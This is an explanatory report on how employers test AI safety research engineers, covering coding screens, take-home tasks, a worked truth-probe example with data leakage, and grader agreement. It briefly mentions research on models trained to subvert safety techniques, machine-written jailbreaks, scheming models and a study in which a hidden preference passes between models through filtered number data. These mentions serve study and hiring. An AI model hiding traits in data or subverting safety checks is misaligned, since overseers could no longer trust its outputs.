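# Coding and machine-learning engineering assessments for AI safety research engineers

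## What safety research engineers do and how employers test them

AI safety research engineers build and run experiments to study how advanced AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. They work at companies that develop large models, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at smaller organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help. How much they help design the experiments varies by employer.

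Employers choose people for this work partly by giving them programming tests. An algorithm interview is a short puzzle on data structures and algorithms, as is common in general software hiring. In a timed coding screen, the candidate works alone and a machine scores the result. A take-home task lasts hours, and the candidate does it in their own working environment. In a debugging exercise, the candidate finds and fixes faults in someone else's code. In live coding, the candidate programs while an interviewer watches; in pair programming, the interviewer works on the problem too. Employers hope these tests will show how well a person runs experiments in an afternoon or so, rather than over months.

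### The work

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job posting from the company that makes the Claude models, lists fairly concrete projects. One is to train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and see how well they succeed. Another is to build tools that measure how well new machine-written jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) work. Engineers also write scripts that produce test questions for models, and they contribute ideas, figures and text to papers. Anthropic wants people who could describe themselves as both scientists and engineers.

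A project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month paid research placement, illustrates the daily work. The fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student developed the same preference. Anthropic reports that the effect persists after rigorous filtering of the data and appears only when teacher and student share the same base model.

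To get from a hunch to a finding like that, somebody has to write code that gives the teacher its preference, generates the numbers, filters them, trains the student, and compares the student's preference for owls with that of a model without the training. Running the code is a separate skill when the models are large. Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, a posting for work on AI systems that only appear to share their developers' aims, lists among its requirements experience with "countless painful issues" such as failing processors and unstable training runs.

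The next step is to check whether the result is real. If the word "owl" had slipped into the training data, the student would have picked up the preference in the ordinary way. The program would still have finished without an error message, and the headline number would have looked much the same. Mistakes in machine-learning code often produce a plausible number instead of a crash, which makes them harder to notice. Once the result holds up, somebody has to decide what to run next. Here, the choices were to filter more strictly and to change the base model, and without those experiments the owl result would be little more than a curiosity.

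### Research engineers, research scientists and software engineers

*Research scientist vs. research engineer* loosely defines the scientist as the person who comes up with original ideas and the engineer as the person who sets up and runs the experiments for them. Scientist jobs, unlike engineer jobs, typically require a PhD or first-author papers at leading conferences. The text adds that some teams don't distinguish between the two roles.

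Most safety teams seem to hire engineers and scientists together. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, advertises both roles in a single posting, *Research Engineer/Scientist*, and decides during the hiring process which one suits the applicant. METR says in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it has merged its engineer and scientist applications. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) describe every job on Google DeepMind's safety team as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science.

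The work under these merged titles still differs a good deal. At the Center for AI Safety, the research director selects the projects, and staff have freedom in how they pursue them. METR wants researchers who can turn a confusing or ill-posed question into a useful proposal, and it expects little software engineering from those with a narrow research focus. Entry requirements differ just as much. The Center for AI Safety looks for several papers at top machine-learning conferences or comparable work at a leading lab, while Anthropic tells prospective fellows that they don't need a PhD, papers or previous experience in machine learning.

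Software engineers are easier to distinguish from research engineers, at least in job postings. In its 2026 posting *Software Engineer, Benchmarking*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, sought someone to maintain the system that runs its benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). It asked for more than two years of professional experience and robust, maintainable code, and treated AI expertise as a bonus. Software written for this kind of role has to keep working, whereas a research engineer delivers a result and may discard the code a week later.

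Epoch also expected its software engineer to pitch ideas for new benchmarks and experiments. In *Careers at Apollo*, Apollo Research asks technical staff for production-grade engineering rather than academic scripting. Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2026 that implementation had become his team's bottleneck, because each safety feature added to the Gemini models has to fit hundreds of interacting constraints. He therefore saw more demand for software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

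Anthropic emphasized different skills in November 2026, when it invited senior people from other technical fields to a paid residency. It wrote that, as models improve, the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most. The two views can both be right, since Shah was talking about getting known ideas into a large product and Anthropic was recruiting people to lead research. But a test that works well for one of these jobs could easily select the wrong person for the other.

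### Experimental productivity

Experimental productivity is how many trustworthy, informative experimental results a person produces with a given amount of time and computing resources. For example, Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, and a fellow who spends it on redundant runs has less left for useful ones.

Speed of implementation, the time from an idea to running code, is the most visible part of this productivity and the easiest to test. In its January 2026 posting for fellows, Anthropic asked for people who can "implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly". The rate of undetected errors is much harder to see. METR is concerned with this rate when it asks for researchers who reliably notice "important but subtle methodological limitations".

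Engineers also need to choose experiments carefully, because a team can run a sound experiment and learn nothing new. They need to use shared infrastructure well, too. Anthropic counts experience with Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines managed by common software) and complex shared codebases in an applicant's favour. An engineer who rebuilds a tool that colleagues already have, or who leaves reserved machines idle, loses days of work, and a test on a laptop would not reveal these habits.

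The newest part of the job is directing coding agents, AI systems that write, run and repair code on instruction. Farquhar and Shah say they mostly care how productive a person will be with strong agents. They allow agents in all engineering interviews and expect most candidates who decline to use them to fail. Apollo Research also wants engineers to use agents fluently every day, but says in its job posting that good software engineers still tend to be the people who get experiments done well, with or without agents. Apollo gives no figures for this, so it is best read as one employer's experience. The claim is plausible, because agents reduce the time spent writing code far more than the time spent deciding whether to believe the output, and understanding the code helps with that decision.

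An engineer who works faster can produce fewer sound results if they make more mistakes. In a hypothetical month, a fast engineer completes 20 experiments, but unnoticed mistakes make 8 of them invalid, which leaves 12 sound results. A slower engineer completes 14 experiments, of which 1 is invalid, which leaves 13.

Even that count flatters the fast engineer, since nobody knows which 8 results are the bad ones. Suppose that every experiment answers a yes-or-no question on which the team had no prior view, and that an invalid experiment gives the right answer half the time, by luck. The fast engineer's answers are then right 80% of the time (12 sound ones and 4 lucky ones out of 20), and the slower engineer's about 96% of the time. In information theory, an answer that is right with probability *p* is worth

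1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits,

where one bit is the value of a fully certain answer. That makes 0.28 bits per experiment for the fast engineer and 0.78 for the slower one, or 5.6 bits against 10.9 over the month. The fast engineer ran 43% more experiments and taught the team about half as much. To pull ahead at the same pace, this engineer would have to cut the invalid results from 8 to 3.

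Real errors are seldom random. A bug that leaks test answers into the training data inflates every result, which is worse than noise because repeating the experiment produces the same inflated results. Automatically scored tests don't measure whether an engineer would think to check for such a bug, as research requires. The employer supplies the test cases, and a candidate who has made a mistake often finds out within seconds.

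### Judging whether a test works

The predictive validity of a test is the correlation between people's scores on it and their later performance. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the scores don't help predict who will do well and 1 means they predict performance exactly.

Calculating it requires a number for later performance. Experimental productivity has no ready-made measure, so researchers have to use a proxy.

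Supervisor ratings probably come closest to measuring the whole job, because a supervisor sees a person's judgement as well as their code. But some supervisors rate more generously than others, and most find it hard to keep their liking for someone out of the score. Undetected errors don't lower the rating. If the supervisor knew the person's test score beforehand, the rating may also partly reflect that score.

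Papers are public and easy to count, but they arrive months late, have several authors, and depend heavily on the choice of project, which in the Fellows Program starts from ideas that Anthropic's mentors pitch. In January 2026 Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers, while on a later page it says that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship. These figures can both be true, since they may reflect different cohorts and definitions, but studies that use different measures might disagree. When most people in a group publish, knowing whether someone has published also does little to separate the strong from the weak.

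Measuring engineers by merged code, meaning changes that a team has accepted into its shared codebase, rewards volume. A ten-line correction that saves a month of results counts for less than a thousand lines of routine tooling, and much experimental code is never merged. Now that agents write so much of the code, employers can learn even less about a person from the count.

Later hiring is an attractive measure of success because an employer must spend money to act on its judgment. Over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, according to the January posting, and over 35% had joined Anthropic by the time of the later page. An offer reflects the employer's opinion and budget, while joining also depends on the fellow's other options. If an employer gives weight to a coding test both when it admits people and when it makes offers, the test will appear to predict success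 partly because it influenced the offers.

### What candidates go through today

Four organisations publish enough about their hiring for a comparison. Apollo Research gives a length for nearly every stage. METR's *Careers* describes a set of stages, of which METR usually uses a combination. Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* gives the stages as they stood in June 2025 for the job described in its *Engineering Lead, Benchmarking*. Epoch AI's careers page of November 2026, *Join us in understanding the path of AI*, lists openings without stages, so the process may have changed since. Anthropic names the stages for its fellows but not their lengths, most of which anonymous candidates report in *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025) on Glassdoor, an employer-review site.

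| Employer | Stages, with stated lengths | Pay for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, 2026 | CV and application questions; screening call, 30 min; take-home task, 2–2.5 h; typically three role-specific interviews, 60 min each; interview with leadership, 60 min | None stated |
| METR, December 2026 | Some or all of: coding screen; take-home work tests; technical interviews; behavioural interviews; in-person work trial, about 2 days | Work tests and trials, with some restrictions; also travel and lodging |
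| Epoch AI, June 2025 | Coding interview; technical interview; interview with the manager, about 60 min; take-home task, 5–10 h | Take-home task |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, January 2026 (Anthropic) | Application and references check; technical assessments and interviews; research discussion. Lengths from candidates in 2025 (Glassdoor): coding screen, 90 min; two coding rounds, 55 min each; research brainstorm, 15 min | None stated |

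Epoch AI varies its hiring stages by role. For another job, in July 2025, it began with a screening task that took between 20 minutes and a few hours. The long paid assessment at the end was the same, and in both cases Epoch graded it anonymously so that a name or CV could not sway the grader.

The Fellows Program has also been changing. One candidate reported in March 2026 that Anthropic contacted references first and sent the coding screen only after they proved satisfactory. In a later posting for the programme's economics and policy branch, starting in January 2027, Anthropic says it may ask for references later in the process. That posting offers a stipend of $4,615 a week, compared with $3,850 in the January 2026 posting, so the older figure may be out of date for safety fellows too.

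These employers differ widely in how much evidence they gather before deciding. Apollo's calls, interviews and take-home add up to between six and a half and seven hours, while the rounds that Anthropic's candidates describe total a little over three and a half. Epoch's take-home alone can last longer than either process, and METR's trial runs to about two days. Even two paid days cost little if they prevent one bad hire, given salaries of $315,000 to $340,000 in Anthropic's alignment posting and £100,000 to £200,000 in Apollo's. A short process may be enough for Anthropic's fellows because the company can assess them during the fellowship itself, which lasts four months at 40 hours a week, or close to 700 hours. Anthropic doesn't promise fellows a job at the end, but says that strong performance may indicate a good fit.

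Employers also test different parts of the job. METR says it evaluates candidates primarily through work tests. Apollo describes its take-home as closely tied to real job tasks, and rules out interviews in the style of LeetCode, a website of algorithm puzzles. Farquhar and Shah also rule out such interviews. Their candidates have a short screening interview, then about four remote interviews on a range of topics, then a round that matches them to a team. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

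One Anthropic fellows candidate's invitation described a 55-minute first round in plain Python, with no machine learning, and a second round on prompting and engineering with language models. The brainstorm, where a candidate can show how they would choose an experiment, took 15 of the 215 minutes. A candidate for an engineering job at Anthropic described a similar process on Exponent, an interview-preparation site: fast coding screens, a 15-minute brainstorm on alignment with almost no feedback from the interviewer, and a 55-minute exercise on how a trained language model produces its output, step by step. Anonymous reports like these deserve some caution, but the format is probably real because both describe something so unusual.

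A guide for people already in a hiring process was written by Yong, a machine-learning researcher who held an Astra fellowship, and Joseph, a research program manager at Constellation, the nonprofit that runs the fellowship. They stress that safety interviews are not standardised in the way that traditional software interviews are, and that teams within one organisation often have their own approach. Some employers devote one or two rounds to safety, and others test knowledge of it throughout the process.

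Interview questions on safety tend to fall into a few types. An interviewer may pose an open problem, such as how to design an evaluation that would detect a deceptive model, and watch how the candidate breaks it down. A good candidate might restate the question, establish what they would need to know first, propose a concrete first step and say what remains uncertain. Other interviewers ask which problems the candidate considers neglected, then push back to see whether the candidate can tell a good objection from a bad one. Others ask the candidate to discuss a past project and the experiment they would run next. Most employers also hold behavioural interviews and technical rounds much like those for research jobs outside safety.

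Yong and Joseph give this as personal opinion and report no survey, but the published hiring stages support their view. The variety makes these tests harder to study. A "take-home task" takes two hours at Apollo and up to ten at Epoch, so if one of them found a correlation between scores and later work, it might not hold for the other.

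## Algorithm interviews and timed coding screens

Algorithm interviews and timed coding screens can test different skills, though candidates often use "LeetCode" to mean almost any coding test. An algorithm interview tests whether the candidate can find an efficient method for solving a small puzzle. In the timed coding screen that Anthropic sends its fellowship applicants, the candidate writes a small program to a specification, then keeps changing it as new requirements arrive.

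Timed coding screens are easy to confuse with algorithm interviews because both can consist of puzzles. CodeSignal, which sells automatically scored programming tests, offers one test with four separate questions, described in its *General Coding Framework*, and another with a single project that grows during the test. A candidate who hears only that an employer "uses CodeSignal" therefore doesn't know which format to practise.

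### The algorithm interview

*How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?* (Bell, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the format with Two Sum, which LeetCode rates as easy. The candidate gets a list of numbers and has to find two that add up to a given target. The obvious method is to try every pair. For 10,000 numbers that means up to 50 million pairs, and doubling the list quadruples the work.

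A better method uses a hash table, which finds a stored item in about the same time however many items it holds. The program goes through the list once. At each number, it checks whether the table already holds a number that adds to this one to make the target, and if not, it stores the current number. With a target of 10 and the list 3, 8, 7, it stores 3 and 8, then reaches 7 and finds 3 in the table. A list of 10,000 numbers now takes at most 10,000 lookups. Computer scientists write this improvement as a change from O(n²) to O(n), where n is the length of the list.

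Candidates typically write their solution on a whiteboard or in a plain text editor while explaining their reasoning to an interviewer. The code is perhaps ten lines long, so success depends almost entirely on spotting the trick that solves the problem.

Some large labs still seem to use such puzzles. Harvard FAS Career Services' *How to Get and Ace Interviews at OpenAI* (2025), which draws on a coaching service's clients, describes medium or hard LeetCode questions and system design questions for OpenAI's engineering jobs. The process for research jobs is different.

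### The staged coding screen

The growing project is CodeSignal's Industry Coding Assessment. It has four levels and a limit of 90 minutes. CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021) gives the expected work at each level:

| Level | New work | Time on this level | Total code so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–4 simple methods | 10–15 min | 15–20 lines |
| 2 | 1–2 methods that process data | 20–30 min | 30–45 lines |
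| 3 | 3–5 methods, some extending earlier ones | 30–60 min | 90–130 lines |
| 4 | 1–2 methods that must fit the existing design | 30–60 min | 110–160 lines |

The times add up to between 90 and 165 minutes, so only someone at the fast end of every range would finish. CodeSignal designed the test this way because it treats how far a candidate gets as a major part of the measurement. It kept the test short because far fewer people are willing to complete one that lasts over two hours. The test also excludes complex algorithms, and even binary search, a standard first-year topic.

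CodeSignal runs submitted code against visible sample tests and hidden tests, and the score depends on how many pass. Candidates can also write their own tests to find bugs, but CodeSignal's *Creating custom test cases for single function questions* says these don't count toward the score.

CodeSignal scores range from 200 to 600. Its general scoring system gives roughly equal base points for each module (a group of one or more questions) and adds a bonus only for modules that the candidate solves completely. The bonus is larger for harder modules and for those that better separate strong candidates from weak ones. CodeSignal's *What are the Industry Coding Assessment (ICA) rules* also lists "communicating business insights effectively" among the skills measured, though it is hard to see how a test in which a machine runs code could measure that.

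In an August 2025 posting for fellows, Anthropic conceded that "most auto-screens are pretty bad" but called its own unusually good, and for some teams as informative as an interview, though it gave no figures. Candidates on Glassdoor say that each level of the screen opens only after their code passes every test on the previous one, and one candidate never reached the last level because of a single failing test. If so, one obscure bug can keep a candidate from attempting a quarter of the project, and two equally good programmers could get quite different scores.

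The score isn't the only factor in the decision, either. Another Glassdoor candidate quoted an invitation that promised a "holistic assessment" of application, score and references. Hello Interview's *Anthropic Software Engineer Interview Guide*, which summarises candidates' accounts for a related job, mentions people who failed with perfect scores and others who advanced without one. The guide and deepsunai's *Anthropic's CodeSignal Assessment in 2026* both mention a six-part version of the test. The deepsunai article is by a career coach who sells preparation for the test and whose evidence comes from three clients.

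### A small store that grows

An invented example shows why the early choices matter. The task is a key-value store, a program that files each value under a name. Level one asks for three methods: `set`, `get` and `delete`. Python's built-in dictionary does nearly all of this, and the quickest solution puts the bare value in it:

```python
def set(self, key, value):
    self.data[key] = value
```

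A second candidate wraps the value in a small record, and has the other methods look it up through one helper:

```python
def set(self, key, value):
    self.data[key] = {"value": value}

def find(self, key):
    return self.data.get(key)
```

Both programs pass level one, and the second candidate has spent an extra minute for no visible gain.

Level two adds prefix search, so `scan("user")` must return every key that starts with "user", along with its value, in alphabetical order by key. Each candidate needs only a few lines. The first candidate's `scan` reads the dictionary directly, as `get` and `delete` already do.

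In level three, every call also carries a timestamp in seconds, and `set` may include a lifetime. A key set at second 10 with a lifetime of 5 should expire at second 15. The second candidate adds an expiry time to the record, passes the timestamp to `find`, and adds one check there. All the methods that use `find` then ignore expired keys.

The first candidate's design has nowhere to store an expiry time. The quickest patch is to add a second dictionary for expiry times and copy the same check into `get`, `delete` and `scan`. Then a hidden test sets a key at second 10 with a lifetime of 5, sets it again at second 12 with no lifetime, and reads it at second 20. The new value should never expire, but the old expiry time, 15, is still in the second dictionary, so the program returns nothing. The candidate sees only that a test failed, and could easily spend ten minutes looking for the reason.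 In the other design, the new record replaces the entire old one, including its expiry time, so this bug can't occur.

Level four adds backups, with the rule that a restored key keeps the lifetime it had left when it was backed up. If a backup at second 12 includes a key that expires at second 15, the key has 3 seconds left, so after a restore at second 100 it should expire at second 103. The second candidate has to copy and adjust only one dictionary, while the first has to keep two consistent and has less time left. CodeSignal warns that by this level a poor codebase is "almost impossible to refactor" (reorganise without changing what it does) before time runs out.

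Candidates get conflicting advice on how much to plan. The coach at deepsunai recommends spending the first twenty minutes on the data model. *I failed my Anthropic interview* (Fail. Learn. Repeat., 2025), an anonymous applicant's blog post, recommends coding at breakneck speed. Twenty minutes is over a fifth of the test, and in the example the better design took about one minute. The habit of keeping related data together helped, and an experienced programmer does this without stopping to plan.

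### What carries over to experiments

The staged screen is similar to everyday research coding. A script that evaluates one model soon has to evaluate five, with three versions of the prompt, and still reproduce last week's numbers. An engineer who can make that change quickly without breaking anything gets more experiments done. The edge cases in the tests, such as whether a key still exists at exactly second 15, also resemble the off-by-one errors that can misalign a dataset without anyone noticing.

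Algorithm puzzles cover less of the work, but they still cover some. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any of 1,000 test questions appears word for word among a million training examples. Comparing every question with every example takes a billion comparisons. Using a hash table, as in the Two Sum puzzle, takes about a million lookups. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, checked 945 public preparation questions and judged that most test knowledge with a plausible use in an ordinary software project. That is a low bar, and Romaniuk doesn't claim that the questions predict performance, but the finding weakens the common complaint that their content is useless. The interview conditions may be more of a problem, since an engineer on the job can look up the method.

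Neither format involves randomness. A key-value store gives the same answer every time, whereas an experiment might show one model scoring 62% and another 58%, each on its own random set of 200 questions. Chance alone typically shifts this difference by about 5 percentage points, so the engineer has learned very little about which model is better. A candidate could get a perfect score on the screen without having to consider chance variation.

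Timed screens also give feedback much faster than research does. CodeSignal tells candidates to press "Submit" often, which is sensible when each try takes seconds. When each try is a training run that lasts a day, an engineer has to reason about the fault first. Research also has no hidden set of right answers to check against. The advice at deepsunai is to treat failing tests as the real specification and adjust the code until they pass, but an engineer who adjusted an experiment until the number looked right would mislead the whole team.

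Numerical error is missing too, because the store handles text and whole numbers, which a program can compare exactly. Machine-learning code often saves memory by using 16-bit numbers, which have limited precision. In the common half-precision format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, so a running count that goes up by one stops there, and the program raises no error.

### Cheap, uniform and open

The best argument for an automatic screen is that it takes almost no staff time, though the employer pays for the test. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* Interviewing each of them for 55 minutes would take about 2,000 hours, or one person's working year. CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Framework* also advertises that candidates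 can submit scores from recent attempts. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant doing this, sending MATS mentors a result from an application to Anthropic.

Timed coding screens score every candidate by the same rules, while in live interviews the interviewer's experience and temperament can affect the assessment (Brown and Vaishampayan, 2025, *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines*).

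Without a quick test, employers often screen candidates by skimming their CVs, which tends to favour people from well-known universities and labs. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no machine-learning experience when they joined, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. A screen in plain Python lets a physicist or a self-taught programmer show ability that a CV might not reveal, but it still favours some backgrounds over others. One fellowship candidate on Glassdoor, who hadn't studied computer science, found it hard to organise the code into classes, which bundle data with the methods that use it.

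### Practice and narrow content

Practice helps with both formats, and some people have far more time for it. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 131 people preparing for technical interviews spent an average of 6.5 hours a week on it, with a median of 4. Nearly all came from two interview-preparation sites, so the typical applicant may do less. Researchers at North Carolina State University and the University of Virginia found that the typical LeetCode user had practised 248 problems, according to eFinancialCareers. At half an hour each, that would be 124 hours, or about three working weeks, which an engineer with a full-time job and small children will struggle to find.

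Candidates can rehearse for staged screens because the task circulates, although these screens were supposed to be harder to rehearse and Anthropic told applicants that memorised algorithms would give no advantage. PracHub's practice question *Design an in-memory database with TTL and backups* has the same prefix search, expiry times and backups, and even the same rule about remaining lifetimes. Anyone who has worked through it will choose the right record structure at level one because they know what level three requires. CodeSignal limits candidates to two attempts in 180 days, but this doesn't stop them from practising elsewhere.

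The blogger at Fail. Learn. Repeat. finished Anthropic's screen with two minutes to spare, and on a later attempt took about 35 minutes. The blogger suspects a bad day the first time, but practice could also explain the faster time. Either explanation counts against the test, because scores would depend on familiarity or vary widely from day to day. This is one person's experience, and most candidates may well be more consistent.

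The other weakness of algorithm interviews is their content. Brown and Vaishampayan retell the best-known complaint, from Max Howell, who wrote a software installer that most of Google's engineers used but didn't get a job there after he couldn't invert a binary tree on a whiteboard. This is only an anecdote, and an employer that hires thousands of people will reject some good candidates under any system. The staged screen avoids this fault but has other gaps, including its lack of randomness and slow feedback. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) also requires candidates to work without AI by default, so the score reflects unaided coding. In one earlier cohort, MATS found that CodeSignal scores did not predict mentors' later ratings of fellows.

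Apollo Research ruled out LeetCode-style interviews in its 2025 posting *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*. It suggests that candidates prepare by building evaluations of AI agents in Inspect, the software its own researchers use. This practice makes candidates better at the job even if Apollo rejects them, which is hard to say of more LeetCode practice after hundreds of problems.

One drawback of this policy is that Apollo, without an automatic screen, decides from the application and a short call who takes a test. It welcomes self-taught candidates and lets applicants link to work samples, but someone with no code to link to can't show any until the take-home task. It is also uncertain whether realistic tests lead to better hires. Brown and Vaishampayan, who favour them, concede that there is little empirical research on how well the alternatives work in tech hiring.

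## Take-home machine-learning tasks

A take-home machine-learning task is a small research problem that takes two to about twenty hours. The candidate usually returns code and a short write-up, and a person reads both. Two candidates whose programs produce the same output can get very different marks if only one of them noticed that the output is misleading, whereas a timed coding screen would give them the same score.

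A work trial usually lasts longer than a take-home and puts the candidate among colleagues. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses a trial but no take-home. Its posting *Research Engineer* describes a 72-minute programming assessment, two interviews and a paid trial of up to a week. METR's *General Expression of Interest*, a notice from January 2023, describes both formats, with one to three work tests, some of up to three hours, and then ideally a trial of one to four weeks. During a trial, candidates have to find their way around a shared codebase, ask for help and recover from a bad first idea, which they have little chance to do in an evening's work at home.

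The boundary between take-home tasks and paid work trials can be blurry. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour), planned to choose an assistant through a paid trial of ten hours a week for two weeks. Participants would pick a research idea and try to make progress on it. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda (2025) asked MATS applicants to do much the same thing as a take-home task, in about 12 hours and at most 20.

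### What the tasks ask for

Employers rarely publish their tasks, since candidates would rehearse them, but job postings and candidates' reports give a fair idea of the common kinds.

Some tasks ask the candidate to implement a method from a paper. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, would be a suitable choice. One of its methods computes the difference between a model's average internal activations on true statements and on false ones. The code takes about ten lines, and the difficulty is in details such as which layer of the model to use.

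Other tasks require a complete training or inference pipeline, the code that trains a model from raw data or uses a trained model to produce answers. Taro's *Machine Learning Engineer Interview Experience* (2023), a candidate's report on a careers site, describes one from Scale AI, which is not a safety organisation. The candidate had a week to train a neural network on text or images to a set accuracy, with a penalty for exceeding 5 million parameters. Anthropic's take-home for performance engineers, in which candidates make given code run faster, is a related task.

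Building a small evaluation of a language model is closer to the daily work of many safety teams. A candidate might write 50 questions, run them on a model and report how often its replies acknowledge gaps in its knowledge. Replies like "I can't be certain, but probably 1987" are awkward to score. Apollo advises candidates to practise by building evaluations in Inspect, which suggests that it sets a task like this, though it doesn't publish the task itself.

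An employer can also send candidates existing results, such as a spreadsheet of 5,000 model answers, and ask them to draw conclusions. This needs almost no computing. For a related job, Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* suggests that candidates prepare by running existing evaluations, which gives them results to interpret.

Nanda's task is the most open-ended and best documented of these. Applicants choose their own problem and receive a long list of suggestions, along with examples of past write-ups. Nanda looks for a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and clear writing, and says the ideal application teaches the reader something new. In one earlier cohort, five of Nanda's eight fellows had little previous experience in the field, so the format can find people whom a CV screen would probably miss, though nobody knows how many good applicants it turned away.

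### A probe for true and false statements

Suppose an employer gives candidates a small language model and 1,000 statements about cities, half of them true ("The city of Lyon is in France") and half false ("The city of Osaka is in Peru"). Candidates have two and a half hours to train a linear probe to tell the true statements from the false ones and write a page on whether the model represents truth.

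A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. The candidate runs each statement through the model and saves the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) in one of the middle layers. If there are 2,048 of these numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₂₀₄₈, the probe learns a weight *w* for each and a constant *b*, and calculates

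P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*₂₀₄₈*h*₂₀₄₈ + *b*)).

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses nearly the same procedure, with 70% of the statements for training and 30% for testing. In the invented task, the candidate trains on 800 statements and tests on 200. A separate test set is essential because a probe with 2,048 weights can usually fit 800 training statements perfectly, even if the labels are random.

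The probe gets 164 of the 200 test statements right, or 82%. The standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), about 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 77% to 87%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, is nearly the same here, at 76% to 87%.

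So the probe clearly beats guessing, but the candidate also needs to know how well a classifier could do without the model. They train a second classifier that sees only how often each word occurs in a statement, and it gets 158 right, or 79%. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calls the score achievable from simple inputs a floor. Garg compared the scores from four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, with a floor computed from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

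The probe beats the word-count classifier by only six statements out of 200. Both classifiers answered the same statements, so the candidate should compare them item by item, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing two models. Suppose only the probe is right on 24 statements and only the word-count classifier is right on 18. The probe's lead is then 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to +9. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests would widen the interval to −5 to +11. The probe may be no better than counting words. At this rate of disagreement, the candidate would need about 900 test statements to show that a 3-point lead was more than chance.

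A candidate could stop there and submit a decent answer, but a better candidate would ask how counting words can reach 79% when the word "Lyon" doesn't reveal whether a statement about it is true. Each of the 625 cities appears with only one country, but 375 of the claims appear in two wordings. For example, the file also contains "Lyon is a city in France". The candidate split the statements at random, which leaked test answers into the training set. For 120 of the 200 test statements, the training set contains the other wording with the same label, and a classifier can classify these correctly by associating "Lyon" with "true".

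| Test statements | Probe correct | Word counts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Other wording in the training set (120) | 104 (87%) | 114 (95%) |
| No other wording in the training set (80) | 60 (75%) | 44 (55%) |
| All (200) | 164 (82%) | 158 (79%) |

On the 80 clean statements, the probe leads by 20 points. If it alone is right on 20 of them and the word counts alone on 4, the interval is about 9 to 31 points. That is slightly too narrow, since some of the 80 are two wordings of one claim and so don't count as fully independent. But the leak had hidden a real difference by inflating the baseline more than the probe. The proper repair is to split by city and train both classifiers again:

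```python
cities = sorted({s.city for s in statements})
random.Random(0).shuffle(cities)
test_cities = set(cities[:125])
test = [s for s in statements if s.city in test_cities]
train = [s for s in statements if s.city not in test_cities]
```

Even a clean 75% wouldn't show that the model represents truth in general. *The Geometry of Truth* reports that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". If this probe labels "The city of Lyon is not in France" as true, it has probably learned which cities go with which countries. A candidate with time left could test the probe on negated statements or ask the model directly whether a statement is correct. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does the latter by giving the model six examples and measuring how much probability it puts on "correct" rather than "incorrect".

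### Scoring the submission

A rubric for this task might give up to three points for each of four parts, and none where the part is missing:

| Part | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Runs after small repairs | Runs as submitted | Also gives the same result every time, and chooses the layer without looking at the test items |
| Baseline | Compares the probe with guessing | Trains a word-count classifier | Also compares the two item by item, with an interval |
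| Leakage | Looks for identical statements only | Finds the same cities in training and test data | Also removes the overlap and reports the new scores |
| Conclusion | Reports 82% | Adds the interval and says that 79% is too close to call | Draws its claim from the clean comparison and names a test that could overturn it |

One candidate submits elegant, reproducible code, compares the probe with guessing, doesn't check for leakage and concludes that the model represents truth with 82% accuracy. That earns 3 + 1 + 0 + 1, or 5 points out of 12. Another submits untidy code that gives slightly different results on each run, but does everything else in the table, and earns 2 + 3 + 3 + 3, or 11. An automatic score based only on the probe's accuracy could not distinguish between them. The ranking doesn't depend much on the weights, because code would have to count for more than 70% of the total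 for the first candidate to score higher.

The rubric's flaw is that it counts one oversight twice. A candidate who misses the leak loses three points for that and can't earn full marks for the conclusion either. Real rubrics have similar overlaps. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the two parts of a research judgement test that 394 applicants took. MATS considered dropping one part to save applicants' time.

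### Agreement between graders

Graders using the same rubric often disagree about code. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) had 28 master's and PhD students grade introductory Java assignments in groups of four, with each group grading the same 40. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.2 for correctness and below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation, all well below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

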